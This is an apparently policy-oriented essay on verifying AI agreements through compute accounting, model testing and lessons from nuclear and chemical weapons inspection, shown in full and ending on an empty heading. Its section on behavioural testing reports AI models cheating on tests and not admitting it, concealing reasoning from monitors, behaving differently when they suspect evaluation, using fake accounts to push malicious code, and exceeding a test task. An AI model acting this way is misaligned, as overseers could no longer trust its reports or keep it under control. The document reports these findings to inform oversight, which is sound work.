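The inspector can first compare the declaration with the electricity bill. The chips should have drawn 150 megawatts for 2,400 hours, or 360 gigawatt-hours. If the meter shows 460 gigawatt-hours, the company has to explain the extra 100, which could run the whole cluster for another 28 days. But if the power estimate is accurate only to within 5%, the margin of error is 18 gigawatt-hours, enough to run 5,000 chips for the full 100 days.

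An inspector can use chip records to find some of what the meter misses. Suppose the company has moved 5,000 of its 100,000 declared chips to a secret site. The inspector picks 60 declared serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 60 are present is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding that some are missing, provided that the company can't bring them back first. The inspector can also check the manufacturer's sales records. If they show that the company bought 110,000 chips, the company has to account for the other 10,000, which could pass 10²⁵ operations in 29 days at the same speed.

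The inspector can make a third estimate from the size of the model and its training text. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. If the company declares 2 trillion parameters and 28.8 trillion tokens, the total is again about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. To check that the company did this training, the inspector can repeat random stretches of the run from saved copies of the model on a trusted cluster and compare the results. Repeating 0.1% of the run would take 1,000 chips ten days.

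A company that cheated carefully could still pass all three tests. It might train the declared model on 95,000 chips, run them at 42% of peak speed instead of the declared 40%, and use the other 5,000 for a secret model. Every chip would be in place, the electricity use would match, and the declared model would have needed as many operations as the company said. The secret model would receive about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to cross the EU threshold. To catch this with power meters and chip counts, the inspector would have to know how efficiently the declared run could have used its chips, to within about two percentage points. Baker and colleagues list estimating that efficiency as an open research problem. A network tap or a whistleblower might be a better way to detect the secret model.

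Nuclear inspectors, who compare the material entering and leaving a plant, also face measurement error. In AI, the compute a company could hide grows with the compute it declares, because a company with ten times as many chips can hide a run ten times as large within the same 5% error. Compute checks can rule out a secret project comparable in size to the declared one, but they cannot yet rule out a smaller one that is still large enough to matter.

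### Why behaviour is harder to certify

Testing a model's behaviour is less conclusive than counting chips, which has one correct answer, because a test only samples what the model might do. If a model helps a tester design a weapon, the tester has shown that it can, but if it doesn't, the tester may have asked the wrong question or the model may be holding back. Baker and colleagues note that testing a company's public products also misses models that the company uses only internally and reveals little about how the company trained its models. A dishonest company might also recognise the testers' accounts and serve them a safer model.

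An inspector needs evidence beyond a model's final score and its own account. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

The best such evidence has been a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. AISI has since tracked this problem in its pre-release model tests. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence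 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at following instructions to leave particular content out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Google and OpenAI have reported similar results for their own newest models.

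Despite these results, AISI considers monitoring valuable where misconduct is hard to hide or requires a long chain of reasoning, and its tests did not measure how often models conceal their reasoning in ordinary use. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A commitment that relies on inspectors reading a model's reasoning could therefore become harder to verify with each new model, even if the company keeps complying.

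Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes. An outside observer has trouble telling whether a model that considers this possibility behaves better because of it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. The good results should carry over to ordinary use if they came from training, but may not if the models merely noticed the test.

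An inspector can use a behavioural test to show that a model is unsafe, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in AISI's testing and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people in a scenario were simulated. They recommend that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasoned that the situation was unreal.

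Anyone drafting a commitment should consider what an inspector can and cannot check. An inspector can check whether a company has kept a promise to run named tests under agreed conditions, allow outsiders to repeat them, and withhold any model that fails, but cannot currently certify a promise that a model will never act against its users. Testing can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after AI agents exceeded their task during one of its cyber tests, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

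### Inspection by consent

Most outside testing of frontier models happens because a company agrees to it. After a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI invited two people from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

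The parties reached an agreement on 29 July. It covered seven questions about a period whose dates OpenAI set, and OpenAI had requested one of the questions. It excluded the questions a regulator would probably have started with: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

Within that scope, the investigators had generous access. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data, for a total of six days. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated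 and closed to its own researchers too.

The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on an OpenAI model. They found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them. Future inspectors will face the same difficulty and may want analysis tools that do not come from the company they are inspecting.

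OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. The public version opened with the investigators' statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

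The arrangement produced far more information than a company blog post would have, and METR was right to call it a good precedent for independent investigations. But OpenAI could have declined it or ended it after two days. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). AISI could not require Anthropic to submit the model, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The EU, by contrast, has a legal power to evaluate models.

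Companies also keep control over what the public learns when several of them take part in the same evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models for its 2026 risk report, but they could approve which non-public evidence appeared in it, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

Outside investigators depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute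 over AI risks*.

### What companies and states want to keep secret

Developers have good reasons to limit what inspectors see. They need to protect their training algorithms as well as their weights, because anyone who learns a better algorithm can save a great deal of money. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, points out that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, yet inspectors already get access to those systems. The institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* quotes her as saying that AI providers could allow the same. Her comparison works well for a national regulator, whose staff can face prosecution for leaking secrets, but less well for inspectors from a rival state, whose government might reward them for leaking.

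For rival states, Baker and colleagues propose putting the company's model and the inspector's tests into a machine that neither side could read from freely. Only a short result would come out, far too small to contain the model's weights. A thousand pass-or-fail results amount to 125 bytes, while the weights of the 2-trillion-parameter model in the example would take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes each. Algorithms are harder to protect than weights if human inspectors come on site, because a person can remember the idea behind an algorithm.

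The tests also have to stay partly secret, or the company could prepare a model to pass them. But that secrecy means the company cannot be sure the tests aren't designed to extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company could approve a program that limits what any test may do, for example by letting it run the model but not read individual weights. Chemical weapons inspectors use a procedural version of this compromise, called managed access, when they visit commercial plants.

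Military work is the hardest case to inspect. Inspectors who have to account for everything a large cluster does also have to check the chips a government uses for classified work, including work unrelated to AI. Rules on military AI would be difficult to verify even with full access, because small models often suffice for narrow military uses and would fall below the scale that inspectors monitor.

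An organisation's ownership of chips is less sensitive than its use of them. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. An agreement could therefore exempt military computing from inspection but require each state to declare how many chips it has set aside for military use, so the other side would at least know the size of the exemption.

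## How the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and what follows a violation

Proposals for inspecting AI across borders often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The Agency sends inspectors to check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, makes its main decisions. The Agency has strong powers to inspect and to compel disclosure, but it depends on the United Nations Security Council to punish a state that cheats.

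### From a promise to an inventory

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept the Agency's safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection. Each of these states signs a safeguards agreement with the Agency, following a model text, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The agreement binds the state under international law, covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and lasts as long as the state stays in the NPT. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT permits, such as fuel for a submarine reactor, but it must keep the Agency informed of the total quantity. An AI agreement that exempted military chips but required states to declare how many they had would work the same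 way.

The state first sends the Agency a report on all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also supplies the design of each facility. It then reports every change in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. The Agency builds an inventory from these reports and sends inspectors to check it.

The accounting resembles a warehouse's. A plant's operator measures everything that enters or leaves each area and periodically counts what is there. The gap between the stock that the books predict and the stock on hand is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

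MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose an area opens the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and closes with 47.5 kg. It should have 50 kg, so 2.5 kg is unaccounted for. Some of that may be stuck in pipes and some may be measurement error, so the Agency states the figure with its limits of accuracy. The method is precise in a small plant. But a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and a 1% error there is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

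Inspectors rely partly on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container they have already measured is intact, they do not have to measure it again. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) lists the concealment methods they look for, including dummy fuel assemblies, false records, tampering with cameras, and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection.

### What counts as a violation, in kilograms and days

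The Agency made the promise not to divert nuclear material to weapons checkable by fixing a quantity and a time. The *Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon if everything else were ready. The Agency's timeliness goals, which set how quickly it aims to detect a diversion, roughly follow those estimates.

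| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
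| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These numbers determine how much work inspectors do. Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty four. If inspectors measure *n* cans chosen at random, they miss all four with a probability of about (1 − *n*/400)⁴, so they need to measure 175 cans for a 90% chance of catching the theft and 64 for a 50% chance. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, they would need to measure 274 for a 90% chance.

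The agency's 8 kg threshold for plutonium and its monthly checks are both open to criticism. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and a monthly check could come three weeks too late if a state already had plutonium metal and a finished design. But everyone agreed to these numbers before any dispute began, so when inspectors find 9 kg missing, the state can dispute the measurements but not whether 9 kg is enough to matter. None of the voluntary AI commitments has a number like this set by someone other than the company.

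### How inspectors get in

Most visits are routine inspections of agreed points in declared facilities. The Agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for others. It may also make some visits unannounced. Under the model agreement, a state can object to an individual inspector, and only repeated refusals go to the Board. In 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the Agency's most experienced enrichment inspectors.

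Under the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that a state may choose to sign, the state must also declare uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site for another inspection, and can swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The state may use managed access to protect commercial secrets. More than 130 states have a protocol in force. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

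If the Agency considers a state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may cover places the state never declared. The Agency must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the Board can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. Even then, inspectors cannot enter by force. The Agency has requested special inspections only twice, in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of a new government, and in North Korea in 1993.

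### What the Board can do about it

Under the model agreement, the Board can act once it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, without having to prove that the state diverted anything. The burden therefore falls on the state, which gains much less by locking out inspectors than it would if the Agency had to find the missing material first.

The Board can then demand that the state correct the violation, and it can report the violation to all the Agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment that the Agency supplied, and move to suspend the state's membership rights. On its own, the Agency cannot fine a state, block its trade, seize its material or enter by force. A state with a serious weapons programme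 probably cares little about losing the Agency's help.

### Iraq and the reform of 1997

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and through the 1980s it let inspectors into Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, about twice a year. They found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets and working on centrifuges, partly at Tuwaitha. Iraqi guards once fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. Iraq had also planned to make a bomb from highly enriched uranium extracted from inspected reactor fuel before the next inspection could reveal the loss.

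Inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had hardly checked whether it was complete. In 1993 the Agency began a programme to close this gap, and in 1997 the Board adopted the model Additional Protocol. But the Board could not impose the protocol, so a state with something to hide can decline to sign it. Inspectors gained sweeping access to Iraq through a Security Council resolution after a military defeat, and no one can plan an AI agreement on that basis.

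A finding in a state's favour does not bind powerful states either. In March 2003 the Agency reported that it had no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the United States invaded within two weeks.

### North Korea's refusal

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. North Korea declared in its initial report that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. Samples of plutonium and waste did not match that account and suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the Agency requested a special inspection of both.

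North Korea refused and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, but still did not admit inspectors to the two sites. In June 1994 the Board cut off most technical assistance, and three days later North Korea quit the Agency. A deal with the United States that autumn froze its plutonium production for eight years.

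When that deal collapsed, North Korea broke the seals, expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed one day was enough because it had served the rest in 1993. The Board again reported North Korea to the Council, which imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme only after the country tested a bomb in October 2006.

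In this case, inspectors used a few samples to expose a false declaration within months. But detection carried no penalty, and the state could end its duty to accept inspections by leaving the treaty. An AI agreement with the usual withdrawal clause would have the same weakness, because a party could run the forbidden project until it was discovered, then leave and keep the model. The drafters could require a party that leaves to accept continued inspection of any chips it acquired as a member, though the party might ignore that duty too.

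### Iran since June 2025

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. The Board found it in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Inspectors had detected uranium traces at undeclared sites, and the finding was based on Iran's lack of cooperation in the long investigation of those traces, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States joined in. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency under a law passed by its parliament, citing the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

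The Agency has not visited the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the Agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the last quarter. The four Western powers that brought the case against Iran complained that the Agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the enriched uranium, meaning the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that lets inspectors trust an old figure. Inspectors can restore it only by finding the material and measuring it again.

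Iran's last verified stock of uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which fits Grossi's estimate that it could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have now missed about seventeen checks. The Agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran disclosed the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes the Agency's confidential report on these matters.

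Iran says that it will resume its obligations when conditions permit and that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. It blames the attacks for its non-compliance. They cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which came before them, but they may partly explain what has happened since. Iran's ambassador calls safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", while the Western powers cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remains. Iran also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme and has asked the Agency to keep what it learns confidential.

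States that declared their data centres under an AI agreement would run the same risk of attack, and a government that expected an attack would have a strong reason to declare fewer sites. The states that join would have to promise not to bomb declared sites, because inspectors cannot guarantee the safety of the places they visit. The Iranian case will make that promise harder to believe.

### Where the veto stops enforcement

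On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. After the Board last referred Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some nuclear work and later imposed several rounds of sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely this time because Russia and China oppose the referral. Any of the Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution.

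On 17 September the United States proposed extending the mandate of a panel of experts that monitored existing sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the fifteen Council members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports. China blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations. Under a 2022 rule, the General Assembly met to debate the veto, but it cannot override one, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains.

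The inequality for deterrence, *pS* > *G*, must also include *v*, the probability that the Council acts on a finding. The expected penalty through the Council is *pvS*. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a breach but the Council has only a 5% chance of acting on it, the state faces 4.5% of the penalty on average. Perfect inspection would raise that only to 5%. States can also impose penalties of their own, and Iran has suffered American sanctions and two bombing campaigns. But such penalties depend on who a state's enemies are and how strong they are.

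Negotiators have found one way around the Security Council veto. When the Council endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, it suspended the old sanctions under a "snapback" rule. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, though Russia and China dispute the result. The rule did not cover the mandate of the expert panel that monitors the sanctions, so Russia and China could veto it. An AI agreement could copy the snapback, but it would have to restore the monitors automatically as well as the penalties.

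### When the inspected states hold the veto

The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, are both permanent members of the UN Security Council. If an AI agency followed the IAEA's procedure, it would refer an American or Chinese breach to a body where the accused country had a veto. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. *v* is therefore close to zero for both countries and for any ally that either chose to protect.

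The NPT requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, so the five permanent members of the Security Council accept inspections through voluntary offers, which cover the facilities they select. For 2024 the Agency could conclude only that the material it had safeguarded at those facilities had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allowed, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This would be the wrong part of the system to copy for AI, because the two countries with the strongest developers would be the main ones to inspect.

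The rule that a failure to verify is itself a finding would transfer better to AI agreements. Under it, a government or company that barred inspectors from a data centre would be in breach, and nobody would have to prove that it had trained a secret model there. The United States and China could each act on such a finding without the Security Council, for instance by ending their own restraint.

The other is pairing a quantity with a deadline. If the significant quantity were 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, then 5,000 hidden chips would reach it in about 58 days and 20,000 in about two weeks, at the chip speeds assumed in the earlier example. To catch a secret run before it finished, inspectors would have to check at least that often, so they would need to know roughly how many chips could be missing before setting a schedule.

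Unlike the figure for plutonium, a compute threshold would have to change as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a regular expert panel revise it, and point to the EU, where the Commission can update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The nuclear agreements are a poor guide here because when the Board adds a substance to the list of safeguarded materials, the change binds a state only once that state accepts it. Under that rule, any party to an AI agreement could keep an obsolete threshold for itself.

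### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those who make the comparison cite the scale of the possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the strategic rivalry over both technologies. Critics answer that AI is software, that it develops faster than institutions can respond, that private companies lead it, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Several critics also point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement.

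The objection about software is the most common, and controlling chips answers part of it. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz includes, argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrate on hardware and researchers prepare the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, concede that chips give off no radiation and are harder to find than uranium, and that nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to the release of a trained model's weights. Unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen model can be copied and given to everyone.

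The IAEA's history supports the objection about speed. The model Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and almost thirty years after the protocol, Iran is not applying it. If an AI agency took six years to fix a gap in its inspections, it would be inspecting a different technology by then.

Hatz holds that comparing AI with the nuclear case is useful even where the two fields differ, because the comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify methods that will fail, and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. This defence is fair but modest. If differences between the fields also count as lessons, almost any comparison will seem useful, and the review covers only works that already treated the nuclear case as useful. The defence gives little reason to think that an IAEA for AI would work.

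Disagreement about AI's dangers may matter less than the critics suppose. Governments rejected international control of nuclear weapons even after seeing what the bomb did in 1945. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body sole control over dangerous nuclear work. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT followed more than twenty years later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what stability would mean and what they would gain from restraint.

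## Why other arms control treaties have stronger or weaker powers

The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect because states signed agreements that admit its inspectors. Other arms control treaties range from letting outsiders visit any site in a country to giving them no access at all.

| Treaty | Inspection | Compelled disclosure | Sanction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
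| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Routine visits to declared sites, plus challenge inspections anywhere, which no member had requested by July 2025 | Yearly declarations | Members can vote to suspend a state's rights | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | None | None, though members have promised yearly reports | Complaint to the UN Security Council | In force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | On-site inspections, once the treaty is in force | Monitoring stations already send data | Suspension of rights, once the treaty is in force | Not in force |
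| New START (2010) | Up to 18 visits a year | Twice-yearly data and notices of changes | Only the other side's response | Expired in February 2026 |

### Opening private plants to inspectors

Private companies own most of the industrial sites that chemical weapons inspectors visit, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for inspecting AI developers. Al Ramiah and colleagues count it among the models for their mechanism to pause AI training. The Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supervises it through a 41-member Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat of inspectors and experts. The ban is hard to check because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas.

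Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their chemical activities every year. The Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. A further category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because a company could convert some of these plants to make weapons. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025.

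| Category | What it covers | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents and similar chemicals, with very few peaceful uses | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some industrial uses, including weapon ingredients | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities | 10 |
| Other plants | Unscheduled organic chemicals above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

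Like other treaties, the Convention binds companies only through national law. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to hand over information and admit OPCW inspectors. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), officials deal with about 350 organisations a year and must send the national declaration to The Hague within 90 days of the year's end. Making or holding a Schedule 1 chemical normally requires a licence. Australia's equivalent act (Australian Government, 1994) makes it an offence to give false statements or interfere with monitoring equipment.

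By November 2025, 131 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had comprehensive laws to implement it and 62 had partial laws or none, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). In those 62 countries, inspectors have rights against the government, but the government may have no power over the company they want to inspect.

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention reach few sites each year. In Britain, 66 organisations declared production of unscheduled organic chemicals in 2025, and inspectors made three visits to such sites. Each organisation therefore had about a 1-in-22 chance of a visit, or 37% over ten years at the same rate. The Convention caps a country's annual inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants at three plus 5% of the number declared, with a maximum of 20, so a country with 66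 such plants can receive at most six.

Money also limits inspections. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March it warned that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from finishing the 2026 programme. The previous October, it had used up its reserve fund because members paid late. The fund covers only about five weeks of work when full.

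Frontier AI would be easier to cover with inspections because far fewer companies develop it. Inspectors could visit every very large data centre each year instead of a sample. Routine visits also do not imply that a company is under suspicion, a diplomatic advantage that an AI agreement should keep.

The Convention also gives countries a commercial reason to join, because members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar incentive for AI chips. If inspectors could check how buyers use exported chips, the United States might replace some country-wide export bans with narrower rules, and chip companies would gain sales.

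### The inspection that nobody requests

Routine inspectors visit only the places that a state has declared. For everywhere else there is the challenge inspection, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, calls a key element of the Convention's verification regime. Any member can request one at any place in another member's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* and the detailed rules annexed to the Convention set out the steps:

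1. The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General, with the information behind its suspicion.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. That takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes out of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
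3. The Director-General notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
4. The accused state must let them into the site within 108 hours of their landing.
5. The inspectors report the facts. The Council then considers whether a breach has occurred and whether the accuser abused its right, in which case it may have to bear some of the cost.

On paper, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a stronger power than the IAEA's special inspection, which needs the state's agreement or a decision of the Board. But no state requested one between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The United States accused Iran of running a chemical weapons programme but never requested an inspection there. After a gas attack killed about 43 people in Douma, Syria, in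 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France responded with air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues for a challenge inspection instead.

The pattern continued in 2026. In February, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from poisoning with the toxin epibatidine. In March the same governments used a milder procedure under Article IX, a request for clarification, which Russia had ten days to answer. Russia answered in eight days, and in May France wrote to the Council again, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

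Governments have understandable reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The accuser has to supply information that may expose a spy. Up to five days can pass between the first notice and the inspectors' entry, and if the accused state cleans the site in that time, the report will appear to clear that state. The accused state can also request an inspection of the accuser. Members have found less confrontational options, such as inviting OPCW experts onto their own territory. At Ukraine's request, experts confirmed that samples from the front contained CS, a riot control agent that the Convention bans in warfare. But the visits were meant to identify the chemical and could not establish who had used it.

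The unused right to request an inspection might still deter cheating, because a cheat cannot be sure that nobody will use it. Syria's record is evidence against this, since its air force used sarin more than three years after the country joined the Convention. In the inequality for deterrence, *p* must also include the probability that some government requests an inspection. If that probability is 2%, *p* cannot exceed 2%, even if inspectors never miss a breach.

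When several African states asked Sudan in 2025 to answer allegations of chemical weapons use in its civil war, the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons told members that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by letting inspectors open an investigation whenever a fixed trigger occurs, such as a shortfall in a count of chips, so that no government would have to accuse another.

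### What suspension cost Syria

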